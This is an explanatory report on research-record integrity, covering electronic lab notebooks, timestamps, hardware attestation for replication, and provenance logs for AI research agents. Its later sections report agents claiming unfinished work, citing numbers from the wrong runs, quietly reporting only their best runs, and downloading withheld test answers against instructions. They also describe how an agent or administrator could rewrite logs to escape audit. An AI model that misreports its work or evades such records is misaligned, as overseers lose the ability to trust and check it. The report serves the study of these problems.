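When a researcher clicks the timestamp button on a finished entry, eLabFTW exports the whole entry as a JSON file, hashes the file and sends only the hash to an outside timestamp service. The default is a free academic service from DFN, the German research network. The service returns a signed timestamp, which eLabFTW stores with the exported file in a ZIP archive attached to the entry. Users can't change or delete the archive.

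An editor who receives the archive can check it with OpenSSL, a free program, without access to the notebook or help from the laboratory.

The legal weight of the result, which the documentation calls a "legally binding snapshot", depends on the service used. Of the services the documentation lists, only Universign and Evidency are "qualified" under eIDAS, the European Union's law on electronic signatures and timestamps; the free default is not. eIDAS gives qualified timestamps a presumption of accuracy in court.

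Users should also check what the timestamp covers. If the exported file only names the blot image instead of including its contents or its hash, someone could later replace the image without invalidating the timestamp. Researchers can guard against this by typing the image's hash into the entry before clicking the button.

Signing is a separate step that shows a particular user approved the entry. Each user has a secret key, which eLabFTW encrypts with the user's passphrase and stores in its database. To sign, the user chooses a meaning, such as "review", and types the passphrase. The software signs the exported entry using Ed25519, an elliptic-curve scheme. It also signs a comment containing the user's name, email address, chosen meaning and the time. The resulting archive includes the public key and a short program for checking the signature.

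Elliptic-curve signatures have looked less safe since the warnings of December 2026. SciMatic Proof, an optional eLabFTW service, signs its receipts with ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum schemes. It is a pilot with no guaranteed level of service, so for now it would work better as a laboratory's second timestamp than as its only one.

### A dishonest administrator

eLabFTW also keeps ordinary logs. It saves every version of an entry's main text, lists changes to other fields, and marks deleted entries as deleted without erasing them. A separate audit log records logins, changes to accounts, exports and new signatures. These logs are very useful against a careless or dishonest user, who can work only through the program's menus.

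The server's administrator can bypass the menus and edit the database directly. The database holds both the entries and the logs, so someone with its password can change an old result and then edit the log to match. eLabFTW's documentation describes the log entries as tamper-evident, but its account of traceability mentions no hash chain or outside copy that would reveal such an edit. Any audit trail that exists only on a computer its owner controls has the same weakness. In a small laboratory, the administrator may be the head of the laboratory or a student who reports to the head.

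Timestamps are a safeguard against an administrator only if someone outside the administrator's control has a copy of the archive. eLabFTW protects the archive from its users, but not from someone who can delete files on the server.

| What the administrator does | Database log alone | With a timestamped archive held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an old result and edits the log | No trace | The archive shows the original result |
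| Deletes an entry and its log lines | No trace | The archive still exists |
| Adds an entry today and dates it last March | Looks genuine | No timestamp from March exists |
| Enters a false result today and timestamps it today | Looks genuine | Looks genuine |

The third row matters only in laboratories that timestamp everything promptly. If researchers timestamp only one entry in ten, a missing timestamp means very little.

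Any user, including an administrator, could also write ten versions of an entry with ten different results, timestamp them all on the same day, and later show whichever suits the paper. Each timestamp would be genuine, because a timestamp proves that a file existed, not that it was the only version. Publicly posting one hash a day for the whole notebook would prevent this, because a laboratory with ten versions of its notebook would have to post ten hashes, and people would notice.

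Signatures in eLabFTW are weaker than timestamps because the secret keys are on the administrator's server. Passphrases protect the keys, and eLabFTW slows down guessing, but a patient attacker may still guess a short passphrase. An administrator could also alter the software to record passphrases as people type them, or create a new key pair in a colleague's name. According to the documentation, a signature is only as good as the evidence linking the key to the person. Researchers could supply that evidence by publishing their public keys somewhere the administrator can't edit, such as a personal website or an earlier paper.

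A junior researcher who fears that a supervisor will rewrite the notebook may not be free to take a copy. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, tells its trainees that departing staff need advance approval to remove copies of notebooks or unpublished data. A timestamp contains only a hash of the entry, which reveals nothing about the research, so an institution has less reason to object to the researcher keeping one. If the laboratory later produces a rewritten entry, its hash will not match the timestamped one. The timestamped hash can't show what the original entry contained, so the researcher would still need someone to produce the original file.

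### From the sample to the file

A notebook entry that is perfectly preserved can still point to the wrong data. A chemist at Imperial College London describes what happens to the records of a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measurement. An NMR machine places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records radio signals from the nuclei of its atoms, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure.

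The chemist submits the sample under a service ID, which belongs to a research group rather than a person. Only the manager of the service knows who the users are. The machine writes a folder of files, including an audit trail with fields for who, when and where. The chemist first believed that the user ID never reached this file, but the manufacturer pointed out that it was there as "jh", which does not identify anyone with certainty. The manufacturer added that the files also contain the serial number of the probe, the replaceable part that detects the signals.

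More information disappears when the chemist opens the data in another program to produce a readable spectrum. That program could pass on an author's name if the instrument had recorded one in the right field, but instruments rarely do. Anyone can type almost anything into the other fields. When the chemist uploads the data to a public repository, the repository attaches the uploader's ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers. The uploader may not be the person who made the measurement, and none of the details the instrument recorded appear in the repository's public description of the data.

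| Link | What connects the two ends | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person to measurement | A group's service ID | Several people share it |
| Instrument to processed spectrum | Details in the instrument's files | Later software drops much of them |
| Spectrum to public dataset | The uploader's ORCID | Someone else may have made the measurement |
| Sample to notebook entry | A label that someone wrote | Nothing checks it |

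The last link, which the chemist does not discuss, matters most for fraud. Suppose the notebook entry for 3 March describes "compound 12" and the spectrometer's folder for it is "jh-0417". If someone attaches folder 0418 to the entry by mistake, both records are intact but the conclusion is wrong, and an eLabFTW timestamp on the entry would preserve the mistake.

The chemist proposes requiring an ORCID at the instrument and carrying it through every later file. A laboratory could track the sample the same way. The notebook would issue a code for compound 12, a chemist would put it on the tube and scan it at the spectrometer, and the spectrometer would write it into its files. The notebook would then store the hash of those files, so the entry and the data would identify each other. If the instrument also signed the files, the code in them would be harder to change afterwards, though someone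 could still put the wrong liquid in the tube.

Some of these breaks may have been fixed since the chemist wrote the account. The manufacturer thought things were "not in such a bad place" in principle, and attributed most of the loss to other companies' software.

### NIH gives up paper

A federal order to switch to electronic records by June 2024 covered NIH's own laboratories. NIH (2024) told staff that they could not start new paper notebooks after that month, and bought them two commercial programs, LabArchives for general use and Signals for chemistry.

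The training slides *Keeping an Electronic Lab Notebook* (Hill, 2024) give 30 June 2024 as the deadline for moving new and ongoing research to electronic notebooks. Projects that were about to finish could continue in an existing paper notebook until the end of the year. Laboratories could also use Microsoft documents on an NIH server. LabArchives doesn't let users delete data, but researchers using Microsoft documents have to remember to follow the rules for paper. The slides tell them to strike through a mistake, type the correction, and add their initials and the date.

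The requirement is still in force. NIH's training site states it, and NIH's *Electronic Lab Notebooks* page, last updated in September 2026, links to the policy and advertises a guide to the Microsoft option. A special guide two years later suggests that a fair number of laboratories chose that option, or at least that NIH expects them to. The page doesn't report how many laboratories have complied. LabArchives' *Internet2 Quarterly Update* reports that its NIH trial grew quickly from 1,000 users to 4,000.

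The change does little directly for outsiders, because the data that NIH requires its scientists to share do not include laboratory notebooks. A reader who doubts an NIH paper can ask for the data behind it, but the notebook is mainly for NIH's own use, for example in a misconduct investigation.

### Who uses notebooks, and why others don't

Other institutions have followed with their own rules. The Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC) requires LabArchives in all its basic science laboratories. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, does not accept paper notebooks. New York Medical College (2025) required the heads of its research projects to begin moving to electronic notebooks on 30 December 2025 and banned paper from 30 March 2026.

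Elsewhere, universities offer a notebook and try to persuade people to use it. Rutgers' *Now available* (2026) announced a university-wide LabArchives service in July 2026, after a university senate resolution and a comparison of suppliers. Harvard's *RSpace Support Group Summary Report* (2026), from the same month, describes a project to get more researchers to use the RSpace notebook. Harvard's library, research computing staff and research office ran the project with a special grant, so making the software available had evidently not been enough.

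The largest figure comes from a seller, LabArchives, whose *OneNote* claims more than 750,000 researchers at over 500 institutions, an average of up to 1,500 each. The company does not explain whom it counts, and it also sells to teaching laboratories, so the total may include many students. Probably far fewer laboratories record every experiment electronically than have an account.

Researchers who stay with paper commonly complain about the time electronic notebooks take. A paper notebook can sit open on the bench and needs no password, while Hill's slides list network interruptions, which delay uploads and viewing, as a drawback of electronic notebooks. Cost also matters, but where the institution pays, as MUSC does, it matters more to the institution than to individual scientists. eLabFTW is free to install, but someone has to run the server, make backups and help users.

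Making notebooks suit the work may be a harder problem. Chemists need to draw molecules, and programmers already keep their records in code files. NIH bought two programs partly for this reason, and MD Anderson also approves specialised systems such as GitHub, where programmers store code. Many scientists would be happy with something simpler. When a biomedical research institute surveyed two groups of its staff, both preferred OneNote, Microsoft's ordinary note-taking program, to a notebook designed for scientists, but MD Anderson specifically forbids OneNote for research records.

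The other common fear is that a laboratory will keep its records in one notebook for ten years and then be unable to move them when the supplier raises its prices or closes. Notebook developers have agreed on a shared archive format, .eln, to make moving easier. The notebook directory of the German university TU Darmstadt has an entry, apparently for eLabFTW, that lists imports of .eln archives from any program that follows the specification.

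When a laboratory moves its entries to another system, the evidence about them may not move too. According to Thermo Fisher's manual, if a laboratory connects its blot software to a different server, the new server will not have the audit data for existing images. If a new notebook imports an eLabFTW entry and exports it again, the file will almost certainly differ slightly, so the old timestamp will not match it. A laboratory that changes programs should therefore keep the original ZIP archives. Anyone can check those without eLabFTW, so they may remain verifiable after the program is gone.

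## Running the analysis inside attested hardware

A laboratory can sign its images and timestamp its notebook and still publish a wrong number, because the program that analyzes the data may contain a mistake, or the authors may report a number the program never produced. Many journals in economics and management therefore ask for the data and code behind a paper, and some have staff who rerun the code. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, proposes that authors run the code once on special hardware and send the journal a signed record of the run. The current version dates from March 2026.

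The hardware is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps other software on the same computer from reading or changing what runs inside it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran.

### The steps of an attested run

Suppose an economist has wage records for 50,000 employees of a company that doesn't allow anyone to publish the records. The economist's paper reports that a training course raised wages by 4.2%.

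The economist packs the analysis code and the software it needs into one file, called an image, and gives a copy to the journal. A cloud company such as Google or Microsoft starts a virtual machine from the image. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so that the cloud company can't read it. It also hashes the image while loading it, and this hash is the measurement.

Before uploading the wage records, the economist can ask for a signed report and check the measurement in it, to ensure that the records go only to the intended program. The program then runs and produces the table with the 4.2%. Because the records arrived after the measurement, software inside the image has to hash them, along with the finished table, and pass both hashes to the processor. Intel's and AMD's reports have 64 bytes for such additions, exactly enough for two SHA-256 hashes. The processor signs the hashes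 and the measurement with a secret key that the hardware protects, and the chip maker's certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine processor.

A reader can then check the report without seeing any wages:

| Part of the report | Invented value | What the reader compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the image | 5d0c | The same calculation on the image that the journal published |
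| Hash of the wage records | 91be | Nothing, unless someone else has vouched for the records |
| Hash of the results table | c3f7 | The hash of the results file published with the paper |
| Signature and certificate | Issued by Intel | Intel's public key |

AI companies could follow the same steps to show which tests they ran on a model.

The first row takes more work than it seems to. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how people build software for these environments, describes three links that a user needs. Attestation ties the report to one program file, reading the source code shows what the program should do, and a reproducible build connects the source code to the file, because the same code always produces exactly the same file. In *Sharing without Showing* (2024), users compile the source code themselves and compare hashes. This check fails if the build inserts the current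 date or downloads the newest version of a library.

Publishing the exact image avoids the problem, but a journal can't always do that. Of the packages Li collected, 30% use Stata or SAS, two commercial statistics programs. A journal would presumably need the makers' permission to publish an image that contains them, and Li also leaves open whether running them this way complies with their licences.

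### Too few people to rerun the code

Journals that check code usually appoint a data editor, who examines the package of data and code that authors submit. Li argues that these editors are too few and work slowly, and that journals routinely exempt papers with confidential data.

*Management Science*, the journal Li used for testing, has all of these problems. In *Reproducibility in Management Science*, Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2023) recruited 733 volunteers, who spent more than 6,500 hours rerunning the analyses in nearly 500 of its articles, or about 13 hours per article. When the volunteers had the necessary data, software and hardware, they fully or largely reproduced 95% of the articles under the journal's 2019 disclosure policy. Across all articles under the policy, the figure was 68%, mainly because the volunteers could not get at least part of the data for 29% of them. The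 journal's editors had checked only that packages were complete.

By 2025 a growing number of accepted papers were waiting for verification. An editorial in Management Science announced a partnership with cascad, a French non-profit agency that certifies code and data. It also announced a $79 fee on each submission to help pay for verification.

### Li's trial

Li's team collected all 352 packages from one volume of *Management Science* and began working through them in order of publication. High-school interns with no experience of trusted execution environments ran them on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Both clouds used Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Older designs such as Intel's SGX protect only part of a program, so authors would have had to rewrite their code to use them.

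A run took 2.3 hours on average. It cost $1.80 on Google and $1.35 on Azure, plus 5 to 30 cents for storage. The protection increased the time and resources used by 7% to 12%. According to Li, checking a finished proof takes milliseconds. Packages that mixed programming languages failed 27% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. The usual cause of failure was software that the authors had forgotten to include.

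Li also reports that 68% of packages worked at the first attempt on Google and 95% on Azure. But the list of individual runs from the first batch shows 15 successes in 20 runs on Google (75%) and 10 in 14 on Azure (71%). The average costs don't match the list either, where successful runs average about $2.05 on Google and $0.91 on Azure. The summary may therefore include later batches. Either way, the computing costs very little.

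Li's comparison with the $79 fee is less convincing. Assuming the journal accepts 8% of submissions, Li estimates that the hardware costs 13 cents per submission, about 600 times less than the fee. But the fee pays for people who can find out why a package fails and for other parts of the journal's work. The journal also waives it for members of its parent society, authors in poorer countries and anyone who claims hardship. Li's figure includes computer time but not the hours authors spend getting their code to run.

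The trial also provides little evidence about confidential data, the most attractive part of the proposal. The team used packages that anyone can download, and some runs failed because they needed proprietary data. Li doesn't describe a trial in which a journal checked the proofs or someone tried to cheat. Getting permission to use the data may be harder than solving the technical problems. A company that lets an economist analyse wage records on one university computer may refuse to allow a copy in Google's data centre, even if Google can't read it.

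### A valid proof of a false result

The attestation report for the wage study would show that this code produced this result from this input. The input could still be invented, and Li mostly leaves this out when arguing that attestation would deter cheats.

The argument uses a simple model. Let B be the value of a publication to the author, S the penalty for getting caught, and d the chance of getting caught. Cheating pays on average if

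B × (1 − d) > S × d

Suppose B is 10 and S is 20. If editors catch one cheat in five, the left side is 8 and the right side is 4, so cheating is worthwhile. If the hardware catches 999 in 1,000, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 19.98. Li concludes that almost any penalty would then be enough to deter cheating.

That works against an author who changes the results after the run, but one who changes the data beforehand still gets a valid proof, and d is no higher than before. Toner-Rodgers, the MIT student who wrote about an unnamed materials company, could have run his analysis in a trusted execution environment. His advisers might then have trusted him more, because he could have given them a valid proof that his code found 44% more materials in his data file.

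Signed data would help, because the program could check a company's or an instrument's signature on the file before analysing it and report the outcome of that check with the results. Without a signature, journals depend on what authors tell them. Management Science's *Code and Data Disclosure Policy* (2019), revised in April 2026, requires authors to fill in a form on submission stating how and when they collected the data and who cleaned and analysed them.

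Faulty code can pass attestation too, such as a program that ignores the wage records and prints "4.2%". A reader would spot this in ten lines of code but perhaps not in ten thousand. Li suggests using AI tools to look for results that the code never calculates from the data, and for analyses that differ from the paper's description. Journals have begun to use AI for related checks. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, told members of the American Economic Association (AEA) that its journals would use a tool called Refine to look for technical mistakes in papers that have received an invitation to revise or are close to one. Authors see the comments and decide which to act on.

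The proof also can't show how many other analyses the economist tried before choosing this one, which is a problem for preregistration.

### Trusting the chip maker

An attested run moves the reader's trust from the author to Intel or AMD. The chipmaker certifies the processors' keys, so anyone who extracted a certified key could sign a report for a program that never ran. Li acknowledges several weaknesses. Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a program's timing or its use of shared memory. Processors save time by guessing what they will have to do next, and flaws in this guessing have exposed protected data. Early versions of AMD's technology also let a malicious cloud operator tamper with a virtual machine's memory, which the current version should prevent.

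Many of these attacks reveal data instead of changing results. A data leak matters to the company with the wage records, but it would not alter the 4.2%. The result is at risk when an attack leaks the signing key.

Li replies that faking a report takes far more expertise than the typical academic fraudster has, while a tidy package of code is enough to fool a human data editor. That is probably true of finding a flaw in a processor, but using a flaw that someone else has found and turned into a program may be much easier, and a paper mill needs only one person who can do it. Li recommends cloud machines partly because an author who owns the computer can tamper with it at leisure.

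A flaw can also cast doubt on old reports, as Nikon's flaw did on every picture its cameras had signed. A timestamp can show that a report was made before an attack was published, but this protects the report only if nobody knew of the attack earlier. Intel and AMD sign reports with elliptic-curve schemes, which may eventually be broken, so a journal would have to renew the timestamps over the decades.

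### What a data editor does

The AEA has run a large programme of human checks since 2019. Its first data editor, Lars Vilhuber, set up a laboratory at Cornell University that now handles about 400 articles a year. The AEA Data Editor counts about 2,791 manuscripts and 4,470 reports to authors so far, or 1.6 per manuscript. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training, and 201 have taken part.

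The students download the package, run the code, compare the output with the paper and write a report. If something is wrong, the authors fix it and the students check again. The AEA Data Editor's *What to expect next* explains that this continues until the package is acceptable. A run inside a trusted execution environment would also stop at missing software, but the environment can't detect that the authors' instructions make no sense.

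People can also check whether the data exist. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code*, when the team can't run the code, it reads through it and may test whether it could get the data from the stated source. That test might well catch data attributed to an invented company, even though an attested run on those data would succeed.

The human programme struggles most with confidential data. Under the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, the team accepts private copies and deletes them after the check, but only if the author has the right to share them. Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, reports that 62% of the 384 papers the team assessed in 2025 used restricted data, and that the team got private access for 45% of those. It did not get access for the other 131 or so, roughly a third of all the papers assessed. The AEA can ask someone who already has access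 to run the code, but it won't always find anyone. Li's proposal would be most useful for these papers, if the data owners agreed to it.

The AEA will probably cut the data editor's budget in the coming years, and Cornell already donates the computing time. A journal with a smaller budget could use attested runs to find the packages that don't work at all, so its staff can work on the rest.

Vilhuber's own answer to the shortage is TRACE, a system in which an institution, rather than a chip, signs the record. A journal, university or data centre runs the code, lists the files present before and after the run with their hashes, describes conditions such as whether the program had internet access, and signs the whole record. By signing, the institution asserts only that it followed its stated procedure, not that the analysis is correct. A working version called SIVACOR exists, and Vilhuber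 estimates that 20% to 40% of AEA submissions would suit it.

Readers then have to trust the institution, which could make mistakes or do a favour for a colleague. But the data can stay in the building, which removes the problem of permission. Partners at central banks and the World Bank are already adding TRACE to their own systems. A central bank that runs an economist's code on its own records can also confirm that the records are the ones it supplied, which a processor cannot do.

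## Records of work done by AI research agents

An attested run can show that one program produced one table. A research agent, an AI system that carries out research steps itself, may write and run hundreds of programs before it writes a paper, and readers need to know which run produced each number. The paper often gets this wrong, even when the agent's files record it correctly.

### Papers that contradict their own logs

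Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, how they would follow up their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine AI agents then attempted each of the 15 resulting projects, all of which needed only a computer. Agents received the original paper, code and data, had no time limit, and had to submit a new paper with their own code and logs. Among other conditions, numbers in the new paper had to trace to an entry in the logs.

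None of the agents' 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work that it hadn't done. Only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code. A paper failed if it broke a single condition, but a pass mark of 90% would have helped only the three agents that already had some passes. Later models did better on integrity. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers and its GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4 and its earlier models on none.

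Lee and colleagues read the full transcripts of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agent had relied on inadequate checks of its own work or had ignored contrary evidence. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished, but based it on the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported "41/41" complete, although four planned runs had never started.

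Most papers also did not include all the required records, such as logs for each training run or a timestamped plan written before the evaluation. Anyone checking whether an agent followed an approved plan would need these records.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

A number without support may be one that the agent never produced, or one that it produced in a different run from the one it describes. The two cases call for different remedies, since the first suggests invention and the second suggests careless reporting. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to find out which is more common. Lee and colleagues had published the agents' files, so in October 2026 the new team could take 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and look for the source of each:

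| Label | What it means | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files contain this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, measure or run | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a result | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 211 results, 53 lacked proper support, and 47 of those had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that software had already traced, so it doesn't directly show how common unsupported numbers are. After correcting for the sampling, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers have the wrong source. They don't call the other unsupported numbers fabricated, because an agent may have calculated a value while writing and never saved it, or copied it from an earlier publication.

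In one paper, the agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the baseline, the standard method it was trying to beat. In another, it reported a standard deviation of 0.045 from a different run as an error. A third paper reported that a method increased the number of operations on a quantum computer by a factor of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

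That last match looks like a coincidence. The files contain so many numbers that when the researchers shifted real values slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the shifted values still occurred somewhere in the files. An invented number would therefore usually be labeled "wrong source" too, so the 81% figure may overstate the share of careless reporting. Careless reporting is probably still common, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues found only a few matches with unrelated lines, and mixing up a method with its baseline is a believable mistake.

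The original grading gives some support to their view. Of the checks on whether the paper's description matched the code, 52% failed. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repeats where the agent had run nine. Only 1% of the checks for results typed into the code failed.

GPT-6 Astra, which was also the most successful agent, did that grading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the figure of 114 failures depends partly on the grader. Both graders gave OpenAI's agents the best marks.

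People make similar mistakes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a program that recalculated about 250,000 statistics from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. But a human author can usually remember which analysis a number came from, or at least be asked.

### Tracing a number with software

Searching the files for a value is almost useless, because the search succeeds for nearly every wrong number as well. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around each match in the files. Its score is

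shared words / √(all distinct words × words in the paper's passage)

Suppose a sentence in the paper has 9 distinct words, a matching entry in the files has 5, and 3 words occur in both. There are 11 distinct words in all, so the score is 3 / √(11 × 9), or about 0.30. The program requires at least 0.12.

The program then repeats the search with ten decoy numbers close to the real one. If the paper gives 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a decoy scores as well as the real number, the match could easily be an accident, so the program certifies only numbers that score better than all ten decoys.

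Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. However, it certifies only about a quarter of all results, and 80 of the 126 uncertified results in the labelled sample were also traceable. An editor who treated a missing certificate as a sign of misconduct would therefore be wrong in most cases.

The AI model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, had the opposite weakness. It recognised nearly all the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 with the wrong source. When the program and the model both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. Neither can assess whether the experiment behind a number was sound.

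These checks depend on the files in the agents' own working folders. An agent could presumably hide a mismatch by editing a results file to fit the paper, and a search of the edited folder would then find support for the false number.

### A log that the agent does not write

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a separate log of what an AI agent does. The company K-Dense offers the program for free. Researchers run it on their own computers and supply their own access to an AI model ("BYOK" stands for "bring your own keys"). The agent, Kady, analyses data, draws figures and writes reports. In the same team's earlier test of nine leading models, the most common failure was claiming more than the evidence supported, which happened in 31.4% of assessments.

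The program keeps two records. One is a notebook in which Kady writes hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions, much as a human scientist would. If Kady corrects an entry, the original stays visible with a line through it. The other is a provenance log, which the program itself writes from the stream of Kady's actions. Kady has no tool for editing this log.

Each action adds one line to a plain text file. The line records the tool Kady used, its inputs, the time, the run and the AI model. It also lists the files the action read or wrote, with a SHA-256 hash of each. A researcher who opens a figure can then see the step that produced it, that step's inputs and every notebook entry that cites the figure.

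The difficult part is connecting files to actions. When Kady uses a tool to save a file, the tool names the file. When Kady runs an analysis script, the program can't see inside it, so it compares the folder before and after and looks for changes. Every connection therefore has a label that shows how well the program knows it. Some invented examples:

| What happened | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
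| Kady saved analyse.py with the writing tool | Observed | The tool named the file |
| Kady ran analyse.py alone, and fig1.png appeared | Observed | The comparison showed a new file and only one possible cause |
| Two commands finished close together, and table2.csv appeared | Inferred | Either command could have written it |
| Kady stated that fig1.png came from counts.csv | Declared | There is only Kady's word for it |

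The program never upgrades a declared connection to a better label. This may matter most for the link between a result and its raw data, because comparing the folder before and after a script runs shows which files the script changed but presumably not which files it only read.

### Catching an outdated figure

Suppose Kady draws fig1.png at 14:03, and its hash begins a2c9. At 14:10 Kady writes in the notebook that the figure shows twice as much gene activity in the treated cells. At 15:30 Kady finds and fixes a mistake in the script, then redraws the figure under the same name. The new hash begins 51fe, and the difference between the groups has nearly disappeared, but the notebook entry still describes the old figure.

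The program marks files as current, stale or unverified, and it flags any notebook entry older than the latest version of a file it cites. Here it would flag the 14:10 entry. The researcher still has to read the entry and decide whether it is now wrong, because a new colour scheme would change the hash just as a new result would.

This check would miss most of the errors in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study. If Kady copies the baseline's score from a results table and reports it as the new method's, the table's hash still matches because the table hasn't changed. The log links actions to files, so it wouldn't show that Kady took the score from the wrong row within a file.

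In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory argue that even a complete log of an agent's calls to models and tools may not show which measurement supports a sentence. They propose that the agent record each claim in a paper as a separate item, with the hash of the evidence file and the exact row and value it used. A checking program would then add its verdict. If an agent wrote that accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points but the cited row showed a smaller gain, a reviewer could find the mismatch by searching for failed claims instead of reading thousands of log lines. This is only a design so far, and an agent could still cite the wrong row if its number happened to match the claim.

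Brueckner and colleagues themselves list gaps in K-Dense's log. The program doesn't hash files larger than 512 MB, and it labels them as unhashed. It misses changes that leave a file's size and modification time the same. It doesn't yet record work that Kady sends to rented computers, or the software library versions and random seeds (the starting values for random numbers) needed to repeat an analysis.

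### Who could rewrite the log

Brueckner and colleagues call the notebook "hash-chained" in their title, but they describe only file hashes and a rule that the program adds lines and never changes existing ones. They don't describe a link from one line to the next, a digital signature or an outside timestamp. The software may still chain its entries, but the owner would control the whole chain.

In this design, the computer's owner can rewrite the log, which is a text file in an ordinary folder. K-Dense advertises that people can open, move and read the folder without its software. A researcher could hide thirty failed analyses by deleting their entries in a text editor. Regular outside timestamps on the log would expose the deletion.

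Kady may be able to change the log too. It has no special tool for this, but it can run commands under the researcher's user account, with the same permissions. Brueckner and colleagues warn that the operating system will therefore not stop Kady from reading the researcher's saved passwords. For the same reason, a command could probably alter the log file. The program would normally record that Kady had run a command, but not what the command did internally. Keeping the log under a different user account, or on another computer, would prevent such changes to it.

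The log is still useful to the person it was built for. A researcher who runs Kady overnight and checks in the morning whether it really did ten repeats has no reason to falsify the log, and an agent that overclaims through carelessness is unlikely to find the log and alter it. A journal editor can rely on it less, because it comes from the author, who may have a reason to change it.

A complete log would also help reveal results an agent leaves out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a test, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Kady's log would list all the runs on the researcher's computer, provided nobody had deleted any.

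### What K-Dense's comparison measured

Brueckner and colleagues compared K-Dense BYOK with two commercial research assistants, Anthropic's Claude Science and Phylo's Biomni Lab, in July 2026. Each received the same 20 research requests, in subjects from cancer to seismology, and returned a folder of reports, data and code. An AI model, Grok 4.5, scored each folder for scientific quality (75 points) and for research execution (25 points), meaning whether someone else could regenerate, trace and audit the work. The average scores, as percentages of the available points, were:

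| System | Scientific quality | Research execution |
|---|---|---|
| K-Dense BYOK | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Science | 74.8% | 26.0% |
| Biomni Lab | 64.9% | 38.3% |

The comparison didn't test the log, so the last column isn't evidence for it. Grok scored the folders that a colleague would receive, and neither the scoring rules nor an automatic check of each folder's contents took account of the log. K-Dense did well largely because Kady's folders usually included a command for regenerating the results and always included a list of the software used. Kady wrote those lists itself, so they are the kind of record that the log was meant to improve on.

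Claude Science may also have done better than its score suggests, because Anthropic's documentation describes a record of code and software versions that stays inside the application, and nobody checked for it. Claude Science and K-Dense BYOK both ran Claude Opus 4.8, so the gap between their scores probably reflects the surrounding software more than the model. One model assigned the scores in a single pass, and it could tell which system had produced each folder. K-Dense employees designed and ran the test, and they call for independent replication.

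### Whether records help a checker

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested more directly whether good records make errors easier to find. Their system saves a checkpoint for each step of a project, including the question the agent was working on, its report on the answer, and a copy of the code at that point. Separate AI "audit agents" can then search the checkpoints and answer a scientist's questions about them.

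In a test published in November 2026, researchers took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying stars that vary in brightness, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the altered ones. They repeated this with five different choices of claims, and did the same for two other AI research systems.

An auditor's F1 score combines the share of altered claims it finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and even accusing all 50 claims would score 0.67. An auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with the report alone. The lower score means that it found at most about 8 of the 25 altered claims.

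Auditors predictably can't spot an altered number without seeing the original. The results for the other two systems are more informative, because their auditors also had records and still did worse. In one report, the researchers raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only 3 of 6 auditors noticed. The summary pointed to a file containing the correct figure but did not include the figure itself. In another case, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

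Queen and colleagues also planted errors in a paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four people had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent. Only 1 of the 21 problems that the first group reported matched a planted error, compared with 14 of the 33 that the second group reported. The groups were very small, and because the second group had both the checkpoints and the agent, the study can't show how much each contributed.

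In a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, an audit agent also used the records to discover that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test answers, which the researchers had held back for final scoring, despite an instruction not to. The audit agent traced the download to a specific round of work. The researchers blocked the relevant web addresses and restarted from the checkpoint saved at the end of round 5. Without checkpoints, they might have had to discard the whole project or might have published an inflated score.

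In the tests with planted errors, the researchers altered the reports but not the records. They didn't try an agent that falsifies its own records, which would be a harder test for any log.

### Three sessions with an X-ray beam

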